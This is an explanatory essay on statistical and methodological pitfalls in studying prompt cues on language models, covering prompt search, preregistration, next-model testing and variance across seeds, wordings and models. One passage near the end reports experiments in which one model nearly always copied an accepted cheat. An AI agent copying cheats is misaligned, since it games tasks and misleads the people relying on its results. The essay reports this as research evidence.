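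The full range of the index exaggerates how much the choices matter, though. The highest and lowest of 2,430 noisy estimates would be about seven standard errors apart even if the true index were always the same. Vaccaro describes the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models show anchoring. The typical index and its variation between models would be better evidence on that question than the extremes.

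Baumann and colleagues found a problem that correcting for the number of tests would not solve. They tested hypotheses about whether a label, such as "right-wing", was more common in one group of texts than in another. By choosing among all the models and prompts, they could produce a false positive for nearly every hypothesis with no true effect, and for 69.7% of them when choosing among only the seven best models. They could also reverse the direction of a real effect in 68.3% of cases.

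But even a researcher who tried only one model and one prompt would have got a false positive 26% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the model. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections assume that each test alone has a 5% error rate, but here the rate was more than five times that, probably because the model mislabelled texts more often in one group than in the other. Testing with just 100 human labels brought the rate down to about 10%. Some of the "false" positives may have been real, since Baumann and colleagues counted an effect as absent whenever the human labels showed no significant difference. Still, a model that labels answers in a study of cues could introduce the same kind of bias.

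### Do searched prompts beat written ones?

Automatic search can test more cues than any other method, so it has the greatest need for held-out questions. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, used GEPA to search for prompts in four studies. Each search started from an empty prompt. A second model proposed new instructions, and GEPA checked each proposal on three questions, then on 150 if it did better than the prompt it came from. Each search made up to 6,000 of these checks, using a sample of 300 questions. Xu and Chen then tested the winning prompt on two sets of questions that the search had not used.

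The table shows the accuracy of one of their models, SmolLM3-3B, on the final test set, in percent. There were two searches per task. The second column shows the score for always giving the most common answer in the search questions.

| Task | Same answer every time | Empty prompt | Searched prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of financial news | 58.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 and 73.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 61.6 | 84.1 | 83.8 and 84.1 |
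| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 11.4 | 35.3 | 35.3 and 35.3 |
| Forecasting questions | 71.6 | 53.2 | 72.1 and 72.4 |

The gains on financial news are convincing. They also appeared in the other model, Qwen3-1.7B, and on both unused sets, where they ranged from 11.9 to 17.0 points. The searches found little or nothing on the next two tasks. The 84.1 for the second search on passages and both scores for exam questions are the empty prompt's scores, because no proposal beat it during the search.

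The forecasting prompts gained about 19 points, and the gain held on new questions. But the model answered "no" at least 92% of the time with these prompts, which scores almost as well as always answering "no". In an earlier study, searched prompts raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B, from 20.3% to about 54% on questions about ageing and health. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 53.9%. Testing on held-out questions guards against choosing prompts that scored well by chance, but it can't show whether a prompt has made a model better at the task.

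Repeating a test on new questions can't reveal a fault in the testing software either. Xu and Chen started the project after a search had found a gain that also held on new questions. Later audits found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer with every question, including the new ones, so repeating the test could not expose the mistake.

Nearly all the searched prompts that differed from the empty prompt contained material that seemed to come from the search questions, such as figures or short quotations, so they were not small cues. The improvement on financial news is therefore evidence that detailed instructions can help a small model, but we can learn little from it about whether a slight change of wording can.

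In the fourth study, models judged whether claims were true or false more accurately with a short handwritten instruction than with the searched prompts, on average. Xu and Chen ran three groups of five searches for each of the two models. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true and on false claims) was higher with the handwritten instruction than the mean of every group. This comparison was not one of the study's main tests, and it involved only one handwritten instruction, but it suggests that 6,000 checks may not find a better prompt than a few sensible sentences written by hand.

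The fourth study mainly tested whether an unbalanced set of search questions makes the resulting prompts favour the common answer. Qwen3-1.7B later correctly classified an average of 57.6% of true claims when 80% of the search claims were false, compared with 74.9% when half were false. The difference was 17.3 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 32.6. Xu and Chen made four such comparisons, so they applied a Bonferroni correction by using 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones. Three of the four intervals excluded zero.

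Xu and Chen nevertheless drew no firm conclusion, because they had broken their own plan. They had promised to record a digital fingerprint of every prompt before the first call on the unused questions, but they saved the fingerprints as each test ran. After they knew the results, a review by OpenAI's coding agent Codex pointed out that, under their rules, any such deviation made all the findings merely descriptive. They accepted this, so five claims that had met their criteria lost that status, although none of the report's 8,426 numbers changed.

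The missing fingerprints give little reason to doubt those numbers, because Xu and Chen had saved the full text of each request before sending it. A more serious weakness is that each group had only five searches, so the effect for Qwen3-1.7B could be anywhere from trivial to enormous. Every search in a group also used the same 300 questions, and a different set of questions might have given a different result.

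## What does preregistration add when an experiment is cheap to repeat?

Xu and Chen knew that they had broken their plan only because they had fixed it in advance. In preregistration, researchers post their plan publicly on a website such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted before collecting data, so that readers can later compare the paper with it.

Research on small cues includes a clear example of the problem that preregistration addresses. Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University reported that larger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recounts that investigators found the laboratory had often reanalysed the same data until something was significant and reported results selectively. Journals retracted 18 of its papers. A public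 plan would have let readers see which analysis Wansink had planned, though he could still have run others.

### What it did in psychology

A registered report goes further than a plan posted on a website, because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. A null result therefore can't lead to rejection. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

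A 96% success rate for ordinary studies is hard to believe in a field with so many small studies, and selective publication and flexible analysis are the likely explanations. But the lower rate in registered reports doesn't mean that half of the ordinary findings are false, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, has a weaker record. Vaccaro cites three comparisons, including the one by Scheel and colleagues, as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But another of the three, which matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones, found that on average 69% of a preregistered study's results were positive, against 68% for the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against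 116. Writing a plan may therefore have led to better studies without doing much to prevent selective analysis.

One reason may be that researchers often depart from their plans. In 2021, Claesen and colleagues reported that only two of 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* had no deviations. Only one of the other 25 disclosed every change.

### A paper on rigour that misdescribed its own plan

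In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new psychology findings can replicate at a high rate when researchers use rigorous methods, including preregistration. They wrote that they had preregistered all their confirmatory tests and analyses. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) contrasts this statement with what the critics Bak-Coleman and Devezer found in the preregistered plan. The plan described other calculations at length, but it didn't define replicability or mention comparing it with the use of rigorous methods.

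The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, saying that the main claim had not been preregistered and that people who had already seen the data had chosen the outcomes and analyses. The paper's authors included the head of the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF Registries, and a member of the Data Colada team.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she writes that she searched for the preregistrations the paper said existed for its pilot studies and found only a handful. She tells readers not to expect practices like preregistration "to transform your results into solid science".

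Preregistration worked in the sense that it gave the critics a public plan to check, which let them prove their point. But by then the paper had passed peer review and its authors had publicised it widely. A paper's claim to be preregistered gives readers little assurance until somebody has read the plan.

### The one-dollar experiment

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) ran a series of economics experiments on GPT-3 for about $50 in total. Vaccaro quotes Horton and two co-authors, who argue that the expense of a traditional experiment limits how many versions a researcher can try. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of preregistering it.

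Readers have less need to rely on the original researchers' word when an experiment is easy to repeat. They had to rely on it for the sixteen years between the original walking study and the replication in Brussels, but a reader who doubts a claim about a prompt can often test it the same afternoon.

Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. For $200 and under two hours of computing, a researcher could run 200 of these experiments and publish the best one, and readers could not tell from the paper that the other 199 existed. She compares this with meta-analysis, where trying another way of combining old studies also takes almost no effort. Meta-analysts now widely endorse registering the plan because they have so many choices about which studies to include.

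Vaccaro has the better argument. An easy check protects readers only if somebody runs it, whereas the researcher who searched through the versions already knows how many failed.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Horton, Filippas and Manning accept that researchers could try many prompts and report only the favourable results. They recommend publishing the code and showing results for many variations of the prompt. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 whether a shop acts fairly if it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then translated the question into ten languages, and had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions and ten more designed to produce different answers.

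Letting a model write the variations is a good idea because it keeps the researcher from handpicking every wording. But the researcher still decides which variations to run and which to report, and Thomas and colleagues point out that researchers need to commit to those choices in advance too.

### What goes into the plan

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI agents. Researchers who use it name the exact model, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and the date they use it. They also fix the temperature, the number of retries and the maximum answer length. Without a fixed maximum length, a researcher could give one condition more room to reason than another.

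The plan contains every prompt word for word, including any system prompt and worked examples. If a second model will grade the answers, the researchers also give its version and prompt.

The rule for handling unusable answers can reverse a result. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right with a plain prompt. When a threat is added to the prompt, the model responds ten times to the threat instead of the question, and gets 61 of the other 90 questions right. If the researcher counts those ten responses as wrong, the threat lowers accuracy from 65% to 61%. If the researcher excludes them, the threat raises accuracy to 68%. Both rules are defensible, so the researcher has to choose one before seeing the answers.

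The most unusual part of the template is the pilot history, where researchers report how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying 15 wordings first isn't misconduct, but readers should know about it because the final wording may have done best by chance.

The researchers also state the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as support. They can add any other analysis later if they label it exploratory. The plan can also include conditional steps, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%.

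### Registering after the fact

Vaccaro's template ends with a declaration that data collection has not begun. A false declaration is risky in a study of people, because participants and assistants know when the study took place. A researcher working alone with a language model can run the whole experiment, see a result they like, and register the plan afterward, with no participants or assistants who know the data came first.

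Vaccaro answers that with a pilot history, a dishonest researcher at least has to tell a specific lie on a public record. That may deter some people, but it doesn't help readers detect the lie.

Even honest researchers can mistake luck for a real effect if they explore before they preregister. In psychology, the preregistered study needs new participants, so luck in the first sample doesn't carry over. But a language model given the same questions at temperature 0 will mostly repeat its answers, so a lucky result will "replicate" almost perfectly. A plan for testing a cue is therefore weak unless it commits the researcher to new questions, a new model or both.

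A researcher could also register ten plans and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF eventually makes every plan public. Neither measure helps much unless someone checks the registered plans.

Vaccaro thinks researchers should share their code but, unlike many computer scientists, doesn't think that is enough, because the code for the final experiment reproduces only that experiment. Someone who reruns the best of 200 prompts on the same questions will get the same impressive score. Code can still reveal mistakes that a preregistered plan can't. Xu and Chen's audits, for example, found that the software was sending the model the correct answers, a fault that preregistration would not have exposed.

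Maziarz warns in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that a field may fill with careful, preregistered studies that contradict each other. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and small changes in design can change a result, so many teams may preregister slightly different experiments. No single plan can fix this problem, which could easily arise in research on cues because there is always another phrase to test. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of prompts and models, with a rule for combining the results.

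### Testing on a model that nobody has released

Thomas and colleagues have found a way to make the declaration about data collection believable. The researcher finishes the prompts and analysis on current models, registers them along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Unless the researcher has early access to that model, the data can't exist when the study is registered.

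The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. It can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, so that researchers don't have to accept a model too weak for the task. It should also specify when to drop a model, since some return too few usable answers, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview did on both tasks in Thomas and colleagues' study.

They tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew that the effect was absent:

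- Models judged whether people or AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written.
- Models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was truly lower about half the time. A false effect meant choosing the second day at least 53% of the time, as if a diet had worked.

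They used 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Some configurations had prompts that favoured the false conclusion, for instance by describing the diet as promising. Others changed only the temperature or showed the model ten items at once. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

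The last column of the table counts all usable results in their data, whether or not the previous model had shown a false effect.

| Task | False effects | Stopped by the next model | All results below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 174 of 197 (88%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 140 of 184 (76%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had produced false effects on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. They disclose that GPT 5.4 was not on the registered list of earlier models, but this hardly matters, because if they had started from GPT 5.3 Chat instead, all five of its false effects would have failed.

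### Would chance have done the same?

Thomas and colleagues say these results arise because a configuration that misleads one model often doesn't mislead the next. For the food diaries, chance is an equally good explanation. If a model chose between the days at random, it would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs of 100 choices. A false effect would then fail to repeat about 69% of the time, even if the next model were identical. The observed failure rate of 72.7% has a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 84%, so it is compatible with chance alone.

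The table supports the same conclusion. A configuration that had just produced a false effect on the food diaries was about as likely as any other to fail to produce one on the next model.

The threshold is also very low. A score of 53 out of 100 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.31, and Thomas and colleagues say that significance at 0.05 would take 59%. Only two of the 184 results reached that level. The researchers chose the lower threshold to catch small shifts, and found similar rates at most other thresholds. Still, most of the false effects that the protocol stopped on this task were too weak for anyone to report as significant.

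In the peer reviews, by contrast, false effects carried over in 26% of cases, although only 12% of all results reached the threshold. Some of these effects probably had causes that several models share. Three Claude models released in a row (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) labelled between 2% and 13% of reviews as AI-written when given ten at once, but at most 1% when given one at a time. A researcher who preregistered only Claude models could have seen this false effect persist through two releases.

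So a false effect can fail to carry over even if the models don't differ. The protocol can still be useful because, like a held-out set, it protects against luck by allowing only one test on answers the researcher couldn't have searched. But it can't protect against a bias that the new model shares with the old ones.

Repeating an experiment on a different model could also reject a real effect. Thomas and colleagues altered the mix of diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, and the next model detected this about as reliably as a repeat on the same model did. However, that difference was in the diaries, where every model could read it. A cue may work on GPT 5.4 but not on Grok 4.20. A failure on Grok would then refute the claim that the cue works on models in general, but not the claim that it works on GPT 5.4.

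The protocol requires researchers to wait for a new model. Based on release dates, someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model from any of the four companies. Someone who accepted only Claude models would have waited about four weeks on average.

### An example plan

This invented plan combines Vaccaro's template with the next-model protocol. It tests the career sentence from the EmotionPrompt study.

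| Part of the plan | What the researchers write |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Adding "This is very important to my career" after an exam question makes a model more accurate. |
| Smallest effect that would matter | Two percentage points. We would not bother adding the sentence for less. |
| Data so far | None from the model we will test, because nobody has released it. |
| Pilot history | We tried 11 phrases on two current models with 300 questions. This one did best, with a gain of three points. About 8% of answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. |
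| Model | The first general-purpose model that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI makes available to outside programmers after today, excluding small and specialised versions. We will record its exact name. |
| Questions | 2,100 questions drawn at random from MMLU-Pro, excluding those from the pilot. The file is attached. |
| First check | We will ask 200 spare questions without the sentence. If more than 5% of the answers are unusable, we will wait for the next eligible model. If more than 90% are right, we will use the harder set of questions, also attached. |
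| Prompts | The question alone, the question with the career sentence, and the question with "This is a question from my notebook". We will ask each question once in each form, in random order, always in a new conversation. |
| Settings | The company's default temperature and reasoning effort, at most 8,000 tokens per answer, and no tools. |
| Unusable answers | We will retry once, then count the answer as wrong. We will not drop any questions. |
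| Main analysis | The difference in accuracy between the question alone and the question with the career sentence, compared question by question, with a 95% confidence interval. |
| Conclusion | If the whole interval is below two points, the sentence has no benefit that matters. Otherwise, if the whole interval is above zero, the sentence helps. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. |
| Exploratory analysis | The notebook sentence, and differences between subjects. |
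| Changes to the plan | We will report every change and the reason for it, and also give the result of the original analysis if we can. |

The smallest effect that would matter determines how many questions a study needs so that its result can support the claim or count against it. If the sentence corrects five answers in every hundred and spoils three, 2,100 questions give 90% power to detect the two-point gain. If the sentence has no effect, the interval from the same number of questions has about a 90% chance of ruling out a two-point gain.

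The interval would extend about 1.2 points on either side of the observed gain. A gain of 0.5 points would give an interval from −0.7 to 1.7, and the researchers would conclude that the sentence has no benefit large enough to matter. A gain of one point would give an interval from −0.2 to 2.2, which is inconclusive.

After an inconclusive result, the researchers might want to add questions until the interval clears one of the limits, which would take minutes with a model. Lin therefore recommends fixing the stopping rule in advance, and this plan stops at 2,100 questions. The researchers could still run a larger test, but they would need to register it as a new study.

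## Does an effect have to hold across seeds, wordings and models?

The example plan for testing the career sentence uses 2,100 questions, but only one model and one wording. Even a clear result would apply only to those seven words in that model. To claim that emotional appeals help language models, the researchers would have to repeat the test with several other emotional wordings and other models.

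### What each kind of repeat can show

| What the researcher changes | What a success adds | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling seed (the same prompts again) | The result was not just luck in generating the answers. | Whether the cue works on other questions |
| Item (new questions) | The effect extends beyond the questions already tested. | Whether it depends on the exact wording |
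| Wording variant | The effect belongs to an idea, such as high stakes, and not to one sentence. | Whether other models respond |
| Training seed (the same model, trained again) | The effect comes from the way developers train the model, not from one lucky run. | Whether models trained in other ways respond |
| Model | The effect is more general. | Whether future models will respond |
| Later version | The effect has survived an update. | Whether it will survive the next one |

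What a failed replication means also depends on what changed. If an effect disappears when researchers rerun the same prompts, it was probably noise, but if it disappears in another company's model, it may still be real in the first.

Rewording a prompt takes judgement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls the choice of acceptable prompts a substantive decision, not a technical one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sensibly says that variants should keep the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. By that rule, "My career depends on this" is a variant of the career sentence, but a sentence that also asks the model to explain its reasons is a different treatment.

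### Why 10,000 runs may not be enough

Suppose a researcher tests *W* wordings of a cue on *M* models, using every wording on every model, with *N* runs in total. The variance of the average effect is roughly

*a*²/*M* + *b*²/*W* + *c*²/*N*

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the true effect across models, *b* is its standard deviation across wordings, and *c* is the standard deviation of a single answer. The standard error is the square root of the total.

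Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 4 points across models and 3 points across wordings, and the model is known to get 50% of questions right without the cue. A single right-or-wrong answer then has a standard deviation of about 50 points. With 10,000 runs of one wording on one model, the sampling variance is 50²/10,000, or 0.25, so the standard error for a claim about that wording and model is 0.5 points. For a claim about models in general, the variance is 16 + 9 + 0.25, and the standard error is about 5 points. A measured gain of 6 points would therefore be strong evidence that the cue works with this wording on this model, but only weak evidence that it works on models in general.

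The table shows what the same 10,000 runs achieve when the researcher spreads them out.

| Models | Wordings | Standard error for a general claim (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.4 |

A million runs of one wording on one model would still leave an error of 5.0. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a similar formula to plan audits of the brands that chatbots recommend, because the formula shows whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both.

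The formula assumes that every run uses a new question and that no wording suits one model better than another. If some wordings do, the variance has an extra term, divided by *M* × *W*. The 4 and 3 are invented, though 4 isn't unreasonably large, since the effect of threats in Dobariya and Kumar's larger test had a standard deviation of about 6 points across three models.

The models in a study may also not be a random sample of anything. *Hidden Measurement Error* treats questions, wordings and reruns as random samples, but treats the model as a fixed choice whose influence researchers should report separately. Lin warns that with fewer than about five independent models, the results describe only the models tested. The figure of 2.1 points for five models is therefore a rough guide, and researchers should publish the five separate results alongside the average.

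### One video in 31 laboratories

The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem about words in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and picks 20 of each. Some of the nouns may happen to be unusually short or familiar. Testing more people makes the researcher surer about those 40 words, but not about nouns and verbs in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the false-positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate, so at least 50% instead of 5%.

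In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) extended the argument to everything researchers keep constant but want to generalise over, including tasks, instructions and laboratories. One example is verbal overshadowing, the claim that describing a criminal's face in words makes it harder to recognise later. Thirty-one laboratories repeated the original experiment in 2014 with over 2,000 participants, and the team reported a "robust" effect in one of two conditions. But every laboratory used the same video of a criminal, followed by the same set of faces.

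Yarkoni reanalysed the data on the assumption that the effect would also vary from video to video, though less than it varied between laboratories. The 95% interval for the general effect then included zero. Nobody can test this assumption with these data because there was only one video. But the original analysis also made an assumption, that the choice of video made no difference.

This limits what close replications can show. They were the right test of the old-age words, because the first question was whether the original result was real. If all of them had succeeded, psychologists would have known that this particular worksheet slows people down. They would still have needed to test other words and other stereotypes to support a general link between thinking of a trait and acting it out.

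### How many observations are there really?

Repeated answers to one question count for less than answers to different questions, and a formula gives the size of the loss. If *n* answers come in equal groups of *k*, and answers in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of observations is

*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The correlation between two answers to the same question is then one third. Asking ten questions 500 times each therefore gives 5,000 answers, but only about as much information about accuracy on questions of that kind as 30 independent answers.

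A few repeats of each question are still useful. In Miller's example, asking every question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Setting the temperature to 0 leaves the variance as high as with one random answer per question, because the model's answer to each question is then always right or always wrong.

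Different questions can form groups too. The MGSM benchmark has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, where many questions are about the same passage, the standard error tripled.

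To calculate the correction, called a clustered standard error, researchers take each answer's difference from the average score, multiply the differences for every pair of answers in the same group, and add up the products. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. In a study of a cue, researchers should first subtract each question's score without the cue from its score with the cue, then apply the correction to the results. What counts as a group depends on the claim. For a claim about models in general, Lin treats each model as one unit, however many answers it gives.

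### How much do answers vary in practice?

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, reports that testing one model twice can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models. On a 100-question test with Miller's even spread of difficulty, two runs of the same model would differ by 4.6 points on average. A researcher who runs a test once without a cue and once with it could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the cue.

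Reruns are often a minor source of variation, though. *CyclicJudge* (2026) breaks down by source the variance in scores that other models gave to five models' answers. For the Qwen model, the variance was 1.53 between scenarios, 0.95 between judges and only 0.27 between reruns of the same scenario. For Gemini and Claude, the estimate for reruns was zero. A good deal of variation remained unexplained for all five models. In a study like this, new scenarios and different judges are much more useful than reruns. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) adds that the field's reflexive response to noise is to "run more items", which doesn't help against some kinds of noise.

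A model's answers can differ depending on who runs it. *The Quine Test* (2026) reports that one model version, served by two providers, gave the same majority answer to 92.5% of a set of two-way choices. Some of the disagreement between two different models may therefore not come from the models themselves.

The effect of rewording varies a lot between tasks. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which changing the label "Case 1" to "(A)" dramatically altered models' moral judgements. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the type of prompt accounted for little of the variation compared with other sources, although the study used only three types. Researchers therefore can't use a value of *b* from another task. Lin suggests testing the treatment together with irrelevant format changes. If the career sentence helps when the answers are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" but not when they are labelled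 "1." and "2.", its effect depends on the labels too.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer across reruns and similar questions. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. Those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on repeated attempts.

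Some of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model with a 97% chance on every question would get all four right 89% of the time on one attempt, and 78% of the time on two attempts. The actual figure is higher than 78% because the failures were concentrated in certain questions. The test also overstates how inconsistent models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers started with questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that they calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole families instead of single questions, which properly accounts for the grouping.

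### Training the same model again

A training seed usually fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training texts. The seed matters most for claims that a trace in the training data changes a model. If a researcher trains one model with the trace and one without it, the two may differ only because of their seeds.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how an effect can depend on the seed. Using three seeds, the researchers trained models on artificial strings of matched brackets and then on ordinary text, and compared them with models trained only on text. The average gain across a range of tasks was stable, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. With a single seed, they could have reported either that the brackets harmed the model's grammar or that they helped it.

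Seeds matter more in some models than in others. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 45 new training runs of small models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that training mostly went the same way, apart from some outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next token. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Larger models can still vary in their test scores. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, larger than any in *PolyPythias*, got very different scores on some benchmarks. Substantial differences remained even when the models read the same texts in the same order.

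None of these four studies tested a cue in the prompt. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model to find out whether its response to a phrase was an accident of one training run. Whether it was an accident matters to anyone who wants to explain the response or expects to see it in the next model, but it makes no practical difference to users of that model, because they all get the same weights.

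### Five models may count for fewer than five

The calculation with five models assumes that their effects are independent. But models share much of their training text, some are trained on other models' answers, and a company often builds its successive models from the same earlier one.

Suppose that, of the variance of 16 across models, 8 is between companies and 8 is between models from the same company. With five models from five companies, the first term of the formula is 16/5, or 3.2, as before. With five models from one company, it is 8 + 8/5, or 9.6, and the standard error for the general claim rises from 2.1 to 3.3 points. Adding more models from that company cannot bring the term below 8. Thomas and colleagues saw this kind of dependence when one false effect persisted through three Claude models in a row.

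Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Miller expects many of the same questions to be easy or hard even for unrelated models. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) looks at which answers models come to favour when they have to pick at random. A pattern of answers in one family of models predicted which answers another family would concentrate on during later training. The study didn't test cues, but it suggests that models can share quirks that nobody designed.

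If a phrase works on every current model because they were all trained on the same web pages, a claim about current models still holds. But the agreement between models is weak evidence that the phrase will work on a future model trained on different text, or for any explanation that doesn't involve the shared data. Whether an effect appears at all can also depend on how the models are related. Subliminal learning, for example, is usually strong only between models with the same starting weights. A good test therefore includes models that are as unrelated as possible, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

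### When one model is enough

An effect confined to one model can still be important if many people use that model. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna nearly always copied an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A company that runs hundreds of gpt-5.6-luna agents needs to know how that model behaved, and the Claude result doesn't refute it. An average of the two results would describe neither model. But the gpt-5.6-luna result doesn't support the claim that AI agents in general copy cheats.

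Yarkoni uses an experiment on cleanliness and moral judgement to describe how researchers can broaden a claim as they gather more evidence. The first study supports a claim about Plymouth undergraduates, 40 words related to cleanliness and six moral dilemmas. If the effect appears again with different materials, the researchers can drop some of those details from the claim. They can make a claim about cleanliness and morality in general only after varying many other features of the experiment.

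The same 10,000 runs can support narrow or broad claims about the career sentence. To claim that this exact sentence helps this model on questions of this kind, the researcher needs many different questions but no other wordings or models, and the standard error is 0.5 points. For the claim that emotional appeals help this model, ten wordings give a standard error of about 1.1 points. For the claim that emotional appeals help language models in general, five models and ten wordings give a standard error of 2.1 points.

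A researcher has to decide how broad a claim to test before seeing the results. Someone who predicts a general effect, finds it in only one of five models and then reports an effect in that model has picked the best of five results. The narrower claim may be true, but it needs a new test on that model with new questions.

A claim about one model can also go out of date. Lin notes that a measure validated on GPT-4o in July 2025 may not work on a version released months later.
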